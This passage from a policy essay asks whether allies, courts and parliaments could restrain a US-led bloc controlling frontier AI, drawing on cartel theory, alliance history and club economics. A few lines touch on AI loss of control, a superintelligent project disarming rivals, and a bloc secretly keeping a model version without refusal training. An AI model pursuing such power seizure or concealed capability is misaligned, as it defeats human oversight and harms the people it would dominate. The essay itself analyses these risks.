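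*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains this with a game of dice. A player who should lose 30% of the rounds is losing 40%. In a fair game, he would lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8% of the time, and at least 40 out of 100 about 2% of the time. He would almost never lose at least 400 out of 1,000, so by then he can be confident that somebody is cheating. A larger cartel also has more suspects, and the cheat may earn a good deal before the others identify it.

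A member of an AI club might cheat by secretly selling outsiders access to a model, or by running tasks for them. The larger the club, the harder this would be for other members to trace. But if every member uses models on American servers, the US government can see who is running what, and may detect the cheating almost at once. Central hosting would then make the club more stable than the groups of colluding firms Stigler described.

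The cartel comparison also fits exclusion better than spying. A firm that undercuts its cartel gains customers immediately, whereas a government that withdraws from a joint surveillance programme gains much less and loses the intelligence. Governments also have no authority above them that could fine them but let off the first to confess, as competition authorities often do with companies.

Joint spying is more likely to be exposed when more governments take part. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of leaking the secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within ten years would be about 33% with two members and 87% with ten. The secret would last about 25 years on average with two members and less than six with ten.

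### Who left, who leaked and who judged

The cases roughly fit this pattern. The rendition programme involved dozens of governments, and President Bush publicly acknowledged the secret prisons in September 2006, about five years after the programme began. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in 1970, and the public did not learn the full story until 2020. But the two operations also differed in how easy they were to detect. Prisoners can eventually talk to lawyers and aircraft leave records, whereas the agencies designed the flaws in the cipher machines to look like mistakes.

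The BND left Crypto in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure had become too great. Iran had arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, which brought bad publicity. This is the kind of pressure one would expect from the cartel argument, but the CIA bought the German share and continued the operation until 2018. The BND did not tell the countries whose messages it had been reading, so they gained little from its departure.

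In the accounts of these three cases, no partner government exposes the others, though allied governments have sometimes refused to join an operation or restrained a partner. Snowden was an American who had worked for the NSA, and Miller does not identify the source who supplied the Crypto histories. Sweden had known about Crypto from the start and proposed the mathematician who helped design later flaws.

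Courts in allied countries did more. El-Masri lost in the United States but won in Strasbourg, where American officials could not use state secrecy to have the case dismissed. A larger alliance has more courts of this kind, which is a real advantage over a host state acting alone. The Liberty claimants waited only 19 months for their ruling, because Snowden's documents gave them grounds to sue. The prisoners in the table waited 12 to 21 years, whereas a leader who used frontier AI to take power might need only a few months.

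These cases can't show how often allies misuse power together. Collusion that is still secret is missing from the record, so secrets look shorter-lived than they are. A list made in 2019 would have left out most of what is now known about Crypto. The record also often omits proposals that allies declined, which makes them seem more compliant than they are. Singh's count of 54 governments does not show how many others turned the CIA down.

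Frontier AI could also make future secrets last longer, because fewer people would need to know them. Crypto's engineers repeatedly came close to discovering the truth. In 1977 the company fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The next year it hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed a cipher so strong that the NSA worried it could not read the messages, and the company put it in 50 machines before managers intervened. AI systems loyal to the owners could have done the engineers' work without exposing the secret. If having fewer insiders cut each member's yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, ten members could keep a secret for about 20 years on average, almost as long as two members could at 2%.

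Better AI would also help investigators, for instance by finding hidden flaws in software or matching flight records to prisoners' accounts. But the countries with the most reason to investigate the bloc would be outside it and would have weaker models.

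## Do allies restrain one another in practice?

Allies who take no part in an abuse may still ignore it, though several writers who favour an allied AI project expect them to intervene. The history of alliances, which is mostly about wars, gives some idea of how often allies intervene.

### Why a coalition might be safer

In Forethought's plan for an international project, MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy alone. First, each government will fear that the others could disempower it, so it will probably demand checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

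Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, independently of the others. A country acting alone runs a 10% risk, while the chance that at least five of the nine want to rule this way is about 1 in 1,100. But an alliance gets this protection only if decisions require a majority of governments. Under MacAskill's plan the United States has 52% of the votes, so the American president can settle ordinary decisions alone, and the risk for those decisions is again 10%.

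Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI might improve its systems so fast that it became, in effect, a world government. It would then be extremely important that the project did not become an autocracy. The note argues that giving several governments meaningful control reduces this risk considerably, because if one becomes more authoritarian, "the others can oppose this".

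The same note includes a point against its own argument. If one country led the race to AGI, others could demand access to the model by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A consortium would be harder to pressure in this way because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile countries outside. Governments that join therefore give up some of their ability to resist the project from outside in the hope of restraining it as members.

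The note also cites a survey of 24 countries to support limiting the coalition to democracies. Across all 24, 64% thought the military or a strong leader could govern their country well, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The lower figure still matters because a party can win power with a similar share of the vote, as Britain's Labour Party did in 2024 when it won a huge majority of seats with about 34%.

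Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares projects run by private companies, by a single government, and by the United States with democratic allies and companies. His definition of misuse includes concentrating power and eroding democracy at home. He ranks the allied project as the least prone to misuse, mainly because it has several decision-makers, and the national project as the most prone. He bases these rankings on judgement rather than measurement, and says researchers have reached no consensus on the question.

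One of Belfield's models for the allied project is the American-led programme to build the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the costs and receive technology and contracts according to their tier. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, which had been making parts for the aircraft, because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles. In this case the leading member restrained a junior ally, and the junior partners could hardly have expelled the United States.

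### What research on alliances has found

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1976 that governments use alliances to manage their partners as well as to pool strength against enemies. Bismarck, for example, used Germany's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary to keep Vienna from provoking a war with Russia. Under much the same treaty, his successors promised Austria-Hungary their support against Serbia in July 1914, which encouraged it to fight.

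In *Warring Friends* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Pressman argues that a stronger ally can restrain a weaker one when it uses its power, but often fails to use it because its leaders are divided, have been deceived, or care more about something else. The United States succeeded in three of the six attempts to restrain Israel that he studied. Since even a superpower failed half the time with a small ally, small allies seem to have poor prospects of restraining a superpower.

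Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, explain more exactly where an ally's influence comes from. Their model has a challenger that makes a demand, a target that can concede or resist, and the target's ally. If the target values the alliance highly, the ally can get it to concede by recommending a settlement. Their statistical analysis supports this, and they conclude that allies can restrain their partners as well as deter challengers.

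This example uses invented numbers to show how an ally's influence works. A country holds territory worth 100 to it, and a challenger demands a part worth 40. Conceding would leave the country with 60. Fighting would give it an 80% chance of keeping everything and a 20% chance of losing everything, with a further loss of 15 from the war either way. Fighting is therefore worth 65 on average, so the country would rather fight. Its ally then recommends conceding and threatens to leave the alliance if the country fights. If the alliance is worth 10 to the country, fighting is worth only 55 and it concedes. If the alliance is worth 3, fighting is still worth 62 and it ignores the advice.

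How far allies can restrain a country depends less on relative strength than on how much that country would lose without them. The Netherlands would lose far more from a break with the United States than the United States would. The objection's second premise is that allies depend on the host state, but that is when they have the least influence over it. Several allies who threatened to leave together would have more influence, because the United States would risk losing several alliances at once.

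A country that avoids war by conceding may still suffer an injustice. In September 1938 France, despite its treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, joined Britain in pressing the Czechs to give up territory to Hitler, and they did. If Washington bullied one member of an AI bloc, the others might similarly advise that member to give in to keep the peace.

Alliances can also make their members bolder. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, accept that allies may take more risks because they don't bear the full consequences of actions that could lead to war, which economists call moral hazard. They argue that this can improve security by deterring opponents, who then avoid a damaging conflict. That may reassure the members, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears that the host state will misuse AI while its allies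 absorb some of the harm.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, analysed alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies allied with one another were more likely to promise future consultation than to commit to active conflict. They argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking promises and so make ones they expect to keep. If the same caution applied to AI, democratic allies would probably agree to consult before certain uses of a frontier model, but would hesitate to promise an automatic embargo on chip equipment if someone broke the rules. Consultation would give them more information and a chance to object, but no new way to stop a use they opposed.

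### Suez and Iraq

The clearest case of an ally stopping an abuse is from 1956. That October, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. They kept the plan from Washington. Israel invaded on 29 October, and Britain and France then intervened on the pretext of separating the two sides.

President Eisenhower was furious, partly because he feared the attack would drive Arab countries towards the Soviet Union. Britain and France vetoed an American resolution in the UN Security Council, so the United States turned to the General Assembly, which called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. The landings went ahead anyway. But investors were selling pounds, Britain was using up its dollar reserves to support the currency, and the Americans would not help it borrow from the International Monetary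 Fund while the operation continued. Britain stopped fighting less than two days after its first paratroops landed. France would not continue alone, and the last British and French troops left before Christmas.

The United States met all three conditions for a check. It found out in time, had a reason to object, and could hurt Britain badly without using force. Other allies did less to restrain Britain. Australia and New Zealand voted with Britain and France. Canada abstained, but its foreign minister, Lester Pearson, proposed the UN force that gave the British a more dignified way to withdraw.

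In 2003 the strongest ally, the United States, wanted to invade Iraq. France and Germany opposed the invasion, and France said it would veto a Security Council resolution authorising it. The United States, Britain and Spain dropped the resolution, and the invasion began on 20 March. By denying Washington the UN's approval, France and Germany probably made the war less popular and more expensive, but they didn't stop it. They also didn't use every means they had, since Germany let American forces keep using its airspace and their bases there.

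Britain tried to influence American policy on Iraq by staying close to Washington. Tony Blair, the prime minister, helped persuade President Bush to go to the UN in autumn 2002, which delayed the war somewhat. But he had already written to Bush that July, "I will be with you, whatever." Nine days before the invasion, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said publicly that the United States could manage without British troops. Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that Blair had overestimated his ability to influence American decisions on Iraq.

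So strong allies seem mainly to restrain weak ones, which would leave the host state unchecked. One of Pressman's cases is an exception. In spring 1954, the American government considered intervening in Vietnam, where French troops were under siege at Dien Bien Phu. Congressional leaders told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that they would not support intervention unless allies, above all Britain, joined in. The British refused and the Americans stayed out. Historians disagree about how much President Eisenhower wanted to intervene, so he may have welcomed Britain's refusal.

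Even so, the case suggests how a weaker ally can restrain a stronger one. Britain could not have forced the United States to stay out, but Congress had power over the decision and wanted British participation before it would agree. Congress could do something similar for AI by passing a law that forbids certain uses of frontier models, such as large-scale surveillance of Americans, unless named allies review and approve them. An ally's refusal would then have legal force inside the United States. The law would work only while the president obeyed it, but it could still prevent many abuses short of a coup.

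These cases are few, and they are famous partly because the allies quarrelled in public. If American officials quietly drop a plan because they expect Britain and Germany to oppose it, historians may never hear of it, so allies may restrain the United States more than the record shows. But all these disputes were about wars, which could drag in allies or damage their interests. Allies would have less reason to object if a president used AI against his domestic opponents.

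### Parliaments, newspapers and elections

Even when an allied government goes along with Washington, its parliament, courts, newspapers or voters may not. Several of them obstructed such cooperation in 2003.

On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament voted on a government motion to let about 62,000 American troops use the country to invade Iraq from the north. More members voted for the motion than against it, but abstentions left it just short of the required majority, and the Americans had to invade without their planned northern front. The day after the vote, the Observer, a British newspaper, published a leaked memo in which an NSA official asked Britain to help spy on undecided members of the Security Council. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, had leaked it in the hope of preventing the war. In March 2004, days after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, Spanish voters removed the government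 that had supported the war, and the new government brought the Spanish troops home by the end of May.

All this made the war harder to fight or justify, but it didn't stop the invasion. Britain's parliament could have kept British troops out, but it voted for war by 412 to 149, with most of the opposition Conservatives in favour. When more parliaments have a say, it is more likely that one will refuse, as Turkey's did, but the most important one may still agree.

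The Turkish vote worked as well as it did because the Americans needed Turkish territory and the Turkish government needed parliament's permission to lend it. Allies could set up the same obstacle for AI by requiring a parliamentary vote before a foreign government could run surveillance or military models in their data centres. This would make it harder for a president to move a forbidden programme abroad. Elections are less useful because they may come too late, as in Spain, which voted almost a year after the invasion.

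In two cases in 2026, allied institutions scrutinised frontier AI directly. Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on American models such as Mythos, and an Australian parliamentary hearing examined OpenAI's breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both institutions held a company to account, but neither did the same for the American government or asked what it was doing with frontier AI.

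Allied governments can question companies much more easily than American officials. The companies want customers in Britain and Australia, and a government can fine them or restrict their business if they refuse to cooperate. An Australian committee has no comparable power over an American general, and courts are usually reluctant to judge a foreign state's official acts. The tests and hearings still have some value against misuse by the host state, because they show everyone what a model would let a government do. But the American government could order a developer to stop cooperating with foreign testers.

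### Will the members stay democratic?

All three arguments for a coalition assume that most of its members will be democracies. V-Dem, a research project, rates countries from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index, which covers elections, free expression, and whether courts and the legislature can restrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the following scores for the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan.

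| Country | Score for 2025 | Rank among 179 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.79 | 12 |
| New Zealand | 0.79 | 14 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 18 |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 |
| Canada | 0.74 | 23 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the ranking of the first seven is not reliable. The American score is clearly lower than theirs. It was 0.75 a year earlier. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. The member that would have most of the votes therefore has the lowest democracy rating.

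Checks by the legislature declined most. V-Dem's measure of them fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. This weakens any plan that relies on Congress to back up allies' objections, whether informally, as its leaders did in 1954, or through a new law. Election ratings stayed the same, but V-Dem reassesses most of them only in election years.

In a commentary for the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They trust the data but object to "inflated language", arbitrary lines between categories and too little attention to uncertainty. They point out that the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. But they don't dispute the American result, which they call the big story and the largest annual decline in US history.

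It also matters to a coalition whether its members' democracies decline at the same time. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Two of the nine founders, the United States and the United Kingdom, are among them. That is about the same proportion as worldwide, so the group doesn't look unusually vulnerable.

The larger number of declining countries might reflect leaders copying one another or similar pressures affecting many countries at once, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The British decline began in 2020, and the report attributes it largely to weaker freedom of expression and media. The American decline began in 2023, so it could make the British decline worse but can't have caused it.

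Even occasional bad periods would greatly weaken the safety in numbers that MacAskill describes. Suppose again that each of the nine leaders has a 10% chance on average of wanting to be an autocrat, but that one period in ten is bad for democracy everywhere. The chance is 50% in bad periods and about 5.6% in the others. The chance that at least five leaders want autocracy at the same time then rises from about one in 1,100 to one in 20.

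A country can also recover. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and its parliament voted within hours to end it. V-Dem has since taken the country off its list of declining democracies. A recovery has followed about 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. The report doesn't include pressure from allies among the things that seem to help, which are strong institutions such as courts and legislatures, an active society with a united opposition, and early action.

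Allies have sometimes tried to restrain one another. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a human rights case against the new regime, which left the Council of Europe in 1969 to avoid expulsion. But Greece stayed in NATO. The United States suspended deliveries of heavy weapons but resumed them in 1970, while the officers were still in power. The regime fell in 1974, after its attempt to take over Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion of the island.

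Hungary is a harder case for the view that allies will stop a fellow member from turning authoritarian. Its score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest of the declines now under way, while it belonged to both NATO and the European Union. The European Parliament started disciplinary proceedings in 2018. Suspending Hungary's EU votes required every other member to agree that it was seriously and persistently breaching the EU's values, and Poland's government, then in its own dispute with the EU over its courts, promised to block this. From 2022 the EU instead withheld billions of euros, which it could do because Hungary receives far more from the EU budget than it pays in. The United States doesn't depend on its allies for money in this way.

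## What happens to the countries left out?

Nine countries would found MacAskill's international AGI project, leaving the other 184 members of the United Nations outside at the start. Some could buy shares later. Until then, they would mostly depend on what the founders chose to give them.

### Why a club stops growing

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share something that is neither wholly private nor open to everyone. In one of his examples, a swimming pool, each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded. The membership is the right size for existing members when adding one more person would save them just enough money to make up for the extra crowding. Beyond that point, they have a reason to turn people away.

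An allied bloc might face a similar choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running frontier AI costs the bloc 120 a year, which the members split equally. Each member gets a benefit of 50, less 2 for every country in the bloc, because the members compete for the same computers.

| Members | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| 8 | 34 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
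| 9 | 32 | 13.3 | 18.7 |

Seven members would admit an eighth because this saves each of them about 2.1 and costs each of them 2. Eight members would refuse a ninth because each would save only 1.7, which is less than the cost. Yet joining would be worth 18.7 to the ninth country, while the eight members would together lose less than 3. A rich applicant could offer to cover that loss, but a poor one might have to stay out.

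Frontier AI is harder to share than most software because running the best models takes many scarce chips, so serving one customer leaves less for another, as Leicht points out in *Cut Off*. He doesn't expect falling costs to solve this, because by the time one model is cheap to run, its successor is more expensive. New members also bring security risks, since thieves have more data centres to target and customers can train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. Cyber and military models are also valuable partly because rivals don't have them, which would remain a reason to keep countries out even if chips were more plentiful.

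Buchanan assumes potential members are identical, so his theory doesn't cover dissenters. If they differ, the same reasoning suggests a club will tend to keep out the countries most likely to restrain it. Suppose the eighth applicant would veto a joint spying programme worth 0.5 to each of the seven members. By admitting it, each member would still save 2.1 but would now lose 2.5, so they would refuse. The people who would be spied on would benefit greatly if this country joined, but they have no say in who joins.

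Real alliances are less calculating than this. Buchanan notes that his theory does not apply when people join a club to enjoy each other's company, and governments also admit long-standing allies. A dissenting country may still get in if it has something the members badly need, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines. The members would have least reason to admit dissenters that contribute little, and they might see many poor countries that way.

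Countries left out of the alliance would find it hard to form another with its own frontier AI, though some middle powers might try to build their own systems.

### What outsiders lose

Being outside the alliance weakens a country's cyber defences, partly because the country has to wait for new models. Leicht expects a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, mostly American firms, and a few months later to everyone else in some form. He puts fast followers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. A hospital in Nairobi might therefore get a model that finds flaws in its systems only shortly before criminals get one that can exploit them.

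A hospital in Kenya would still benefit if Microsoft used early access to frontier AI to repair Windows. But nobody with early access may be checking software written in Kenya. Published repairs also help attackers work out what the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install the repairs at risk. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, warns that many developing countries are especially exposed because their critical infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies rely on a few digital platforms.

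The bloc may not want every flaw fixed. Leicht suggests the NSA would like to know which flaws a new model can find, so that it can exploit them before anyone fixes them. A country outside the bloc might then need protection from the same governments it was asking for help.

Waiting also makes outsiders dependent. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still mostly in the United States and China. Leicht expects Washington to use access as a bargaining tool in other disputes, just as it has threatened to withhold intelligence during trade negotiations. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on an American model might have to offer a mining concession or its UN vote to keep access.

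The country could buy from China instead, but it could then come to depend on China too. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the two powers increases the pressure on poorer countries as they choose allies and suppliers.

Outsiders may also fear that the bloc will end up ruling them. Forethought warns that this fear could lead them to steal a model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project physically. They could do so even if the bloc meant no harm. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the bloc came to dominate it. Sabotage would halve the chance of domination but bring retaliation, with a loss of 20. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of domination without it is above 40%.

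Few outsiders are strong enough to try this, and the bloc has the most reason to reassure those that are. According to VOA, senior American and Chinese officials met in September 2026 and discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, though it was not yet in operation by mid-November. They also planned to work out how to share methods for testing advanced systems. A country that can't threaten the United States is unlikely to get a similar offer.

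### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would use exclusion to persuade countries to join. In 2024 he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its AI supply chain, expand its systems quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

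In June 2026, Amodei set out the idea in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. The coalition is therefore more open than Buchanan's clubs, which stop growing at the size that suits their members.

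But Amodei also wants staying outside to become "less and less attractive", and he is inconsistent about who would lose access to chips. At one point he would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and at another he would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to "adversaries". The difference would matter a great deal to a country such as Indonesia if it wanted to stay neutral.

Some outsiders might welcome the coalition anyway. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a small democracy next to a hostile autocracy might want the coalition to be as strong as possible, even before it could join. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, and the people living under a repressive regime would be outsiders too.

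Amodei's safeguards mainly protect people inside the member countries. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, for example if Russia invades Ukraine. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) objects that the dangers of such weapons do not stop at national borders. A country under invasion might well need them, but none of Amodei's principles expressly stops a member from using AI to spy on people in a neutral country or interfere in its elections.

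### Two replies

The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the entente when Amodei first proposed it. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that China would respond by racing too, and that both sides would neglect safety to win. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the winner would lose control of its own system and everyone would suffer, including outsiders who never chose to race.

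Tegmark would prefer countries to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes. Developers would have to hold back AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety, like those jet engine makers provide. A reader commenting on his essay identified a crux in the dispute. People who most fear loss of control have good reason to oppose a race, while those who think lasting authoritarian rule is more likely may accept the risk. In his 2026 essay, Amodei partly answers Tegmark by calling for independent testing of frontier models and for letting governments block dangerous ones. But his coalition would still try to stay ahead of China.

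Tegmark's plan would not give outsiders much freedom either. He expects that once the United States and China have both adopted safety standards, they will have an incentive to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting the standards too. That might prevent a catastrophe, but two countries would be setting the rules for all the others.

In his reply to the 2026 essay, Ryan focuses more on who takes part. An engineered virus could kill people in any country, whichever side its government was on. He argues that a closed coalition can't easily inspect places it doesn't trust, and that countries are less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Amodei mentions developing countries only once in his essay, as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on ways to verify compliance and to give the most exposed countries a central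 role in setting standards. He would also give a body with broad membership the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan admits that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent years on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections as evidence that rivals can belong to the same system. But that treaty is also a kind of club, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them.

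Club theory supports Ryan on sharing warnings. Buchanan observes that when people can use something without leaving less for anyone else, any group that excludes someone is too small. Warnings about new software flaws or escaped models come close to meeting that condition, at least once a repair is ready, so the bloc should share them widely. The argument is much weaker for access to a frontier model, which takes up scarce chips and could help an attacker.

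### Who speaks for the outsiders?

A UN report counted 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). That is about 61% of UN members. In June 2026, iAfrica quoted Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, repeating the figure and adding that only seven developed countries take part in all the major initiatives. He warned that unless this changed, "exclusive clubs" would continue to write the rules.

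The figures date from 2024, when a UN advisory body examined seven initiatives outside the UN. One was a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have joined them all, which makes the 118 the more informative number.

The UN has since created a forum that every member state can attend, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Governments use it to share good practices and look for common approaches. Countries that attend can state their views, but they don't get access to frontier AI or a vote on how others use it.

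According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, only the United States pushed back against the Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China sided with developing countries and warned against a "club of wealthy nations". China made a similar complaint in November 2026, after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA paraphrased foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groupings.

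Everyone in this debate has interests of their own.

| Who | What they want | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies with common safety rules | Testing requirements that burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, and better relations with Washington |
| Tegmark | Safety standards and no race to AGI | More demand for AI safety research, which his group at MIT does |
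| Ryan | Global rules, with a large role for the UN | Influence for an institution whose reform he often writes about |
| Chinese foreign ministry | No exclusive groupings | Easier access to chips, and support from developing countries |
| US government | No global governance of AI | Continued control over American models |

The researchers who attribute these interests to Amodei work at Fudan University in China, a country that his coalition would cut off from advanced chips. They concede that closeness to Washington can also hurt Anthropic. The June order shut out Anthropic's foreign customers a day after Amodei published his essay.

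China's complaint could be valid even though China would benefit from an end to the chip controls. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' group at the UN, also called for action on unequal infrastructure and skills. A stronger objection to China's position is that VOA reports no offer from Mao to give other countries a say over Chinese systems.

### Does it help to count heads?

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought defends limited membership with a calculation. Replacing a single ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, or eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more order of magnitude. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding autocracy rather than from including everyone.

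The figures roughly fit MacAskill's plan. About 760 million people live in the nine founding countries, so including the whole world would multiply the number of people represented by about 11. But that last step would add some 7.4 billion people, nearly ten times as many as the first step. The first step looks much bigger only because orders of magnitude measure ratios.

Forethought uses the calculation to measure moral diversity, and the ratio makes some sense for that purpose. If one project is going to shape the distant future, it matters that it draws on many moral views, and a few hundred million people will hold most of the common ones. But these people are not a random sample of humanity, because all nine founding countries are rich and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East.

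The number of people the bloc represents is a poor guide to how safe outsiders are. Suppose the bloc could take 1 from every outsider and divide the proceeds among its residents. Each resident would gain almost 10. Every member government might approve this, and so might a dictator running the same bloc. A coalition of democracies would probably treat outsiders better than a dictator would, because journalists, courts and voters might object on principle. But that protection depends on whether they care about foreigners, and doubling the bloc's population would not necessarily make them care more.

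Forethought gives other reasons for limited membership. It doubts that the United States would accept global democracy, and fears that pushing for it would make Washington more likely to build AGI alone. That might leave a country that wants to restrain Washington worse off. Forethought also points out that most of the beings who matter morally are animals, digital minds or people not yet born, who would have no vote whether membership was limited or global. This makes the gain from giving more living people a vote relatively smaller, but it doesn't justify leaving those people unprotected.

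Its other argument rests on the survey in which support for strong-leader or military rule was 64% overall but 31% in the likely member countries. This suggests a global electorate might be more willing to hand power to an autocrat. But the question was about people's own countries, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may still hate having a foreign one. The averages also leave out differences between countries, and the overall figure depends on whether larger countries count for more. The survey gives some reason to be careful about sharing control, but no reason to deny protection to the 36% who did not favour such rule.

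Giving every government a vote would not represent every person, since many people can't remove their government. A dictator with a seat might use it to get surveillance tools. Forethought is therefore reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. It would offer excluded countries major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

### Gifts and promises

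Benefits can be generous without changing who has power. MacAskill's plan reserves 10% of the project for countries in good standing. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and all outsiders qualified and received 10% of it, they would get about $13.50 per person. The American share of 52% would come to about $1,500 per person. Even $13.50 per person could pay for a lot of vaccines in a poor country, but it would not give that country any say over the project's military use.

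Wiaterek and Snoeij find that earlier attempts at benefit-sharing have a mixed record. Poorer countries have provided genetic resources for medical research but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. UN members agreed that exploring outer space should benefit all humankind, yet poorer countries still lag in using space technology for their economies.

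The two researchers suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms. Their main example is India, a huge market and OpenAI's second largest. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration. It may speak up for poorer countries from inside, but its signature also shows how a club can weaken the opposition. The outsiders a club most wants to admit often have the most bargaining power, and once they join, the rest have to negotiate without them.

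Access to models would help outsiders defend themselves and develop their economies. If they use the models on the bloc's servers, they have little reassurance, because the bloc can cut them off, as Washington did to its own allies in June 2026. Copies that outsiders could run themselves would be much harder to take back, but the bloc would give up some power by sharing them, since it could no longer stop outsiders from using them for attacks or passing them on.

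Countries outside the bloc may not believe its promise to respect their sovereignty, even if the bloc is sincere, because they can foresee that it may later have a reason to break the promise. Suppose the bloc would gain 50 by breaking it. If other countries can make the bloc lose 60 in response, it will keep its word. If AI later makes the bloc so strong that they can make it lose only 10, it will have a reason to break the promise.

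Forethought itself warns that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. If it did, the project could still choose to hand power back, but no treaty signed beforehand could force the bloc to keep its word.

If AI gives the bloc a smaller advantage, several measures could make its promises easier to believe. It could put money or equipment under a neutral country's control before outsiders gave up anything in return. It could let foreigners sue in its members' courts, much as El-Masri sued Macedonia in Strasbourg. It could also train its models to refuse to attack countries that keep an agreement, and let those countries test the models, though it might secretly keep a version without that training.

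Leicht suggests a bargain for American allies that some outsiders could copy. A country would supply cheap energy to an American company's data centre in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke the deal, its expensive data centre would lose power. If Washington forced the company to break it, the technology industry would object loudly. This could work for a country with plenty of spare electricity, but many of the countries most exposed to cyberattack have none.

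Before releasing a dangerous cyber model, the bloc could use it to find and repair security flaws in those countries' hospitals, banks and power grids. The countries would have to let foreign experts into sensitive systems, and some would reasonably refuse. But the bloc could not take the repairs back later, and the repairs would not give the countries a new weapon.

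## Would a wider or more mixed circle do better?

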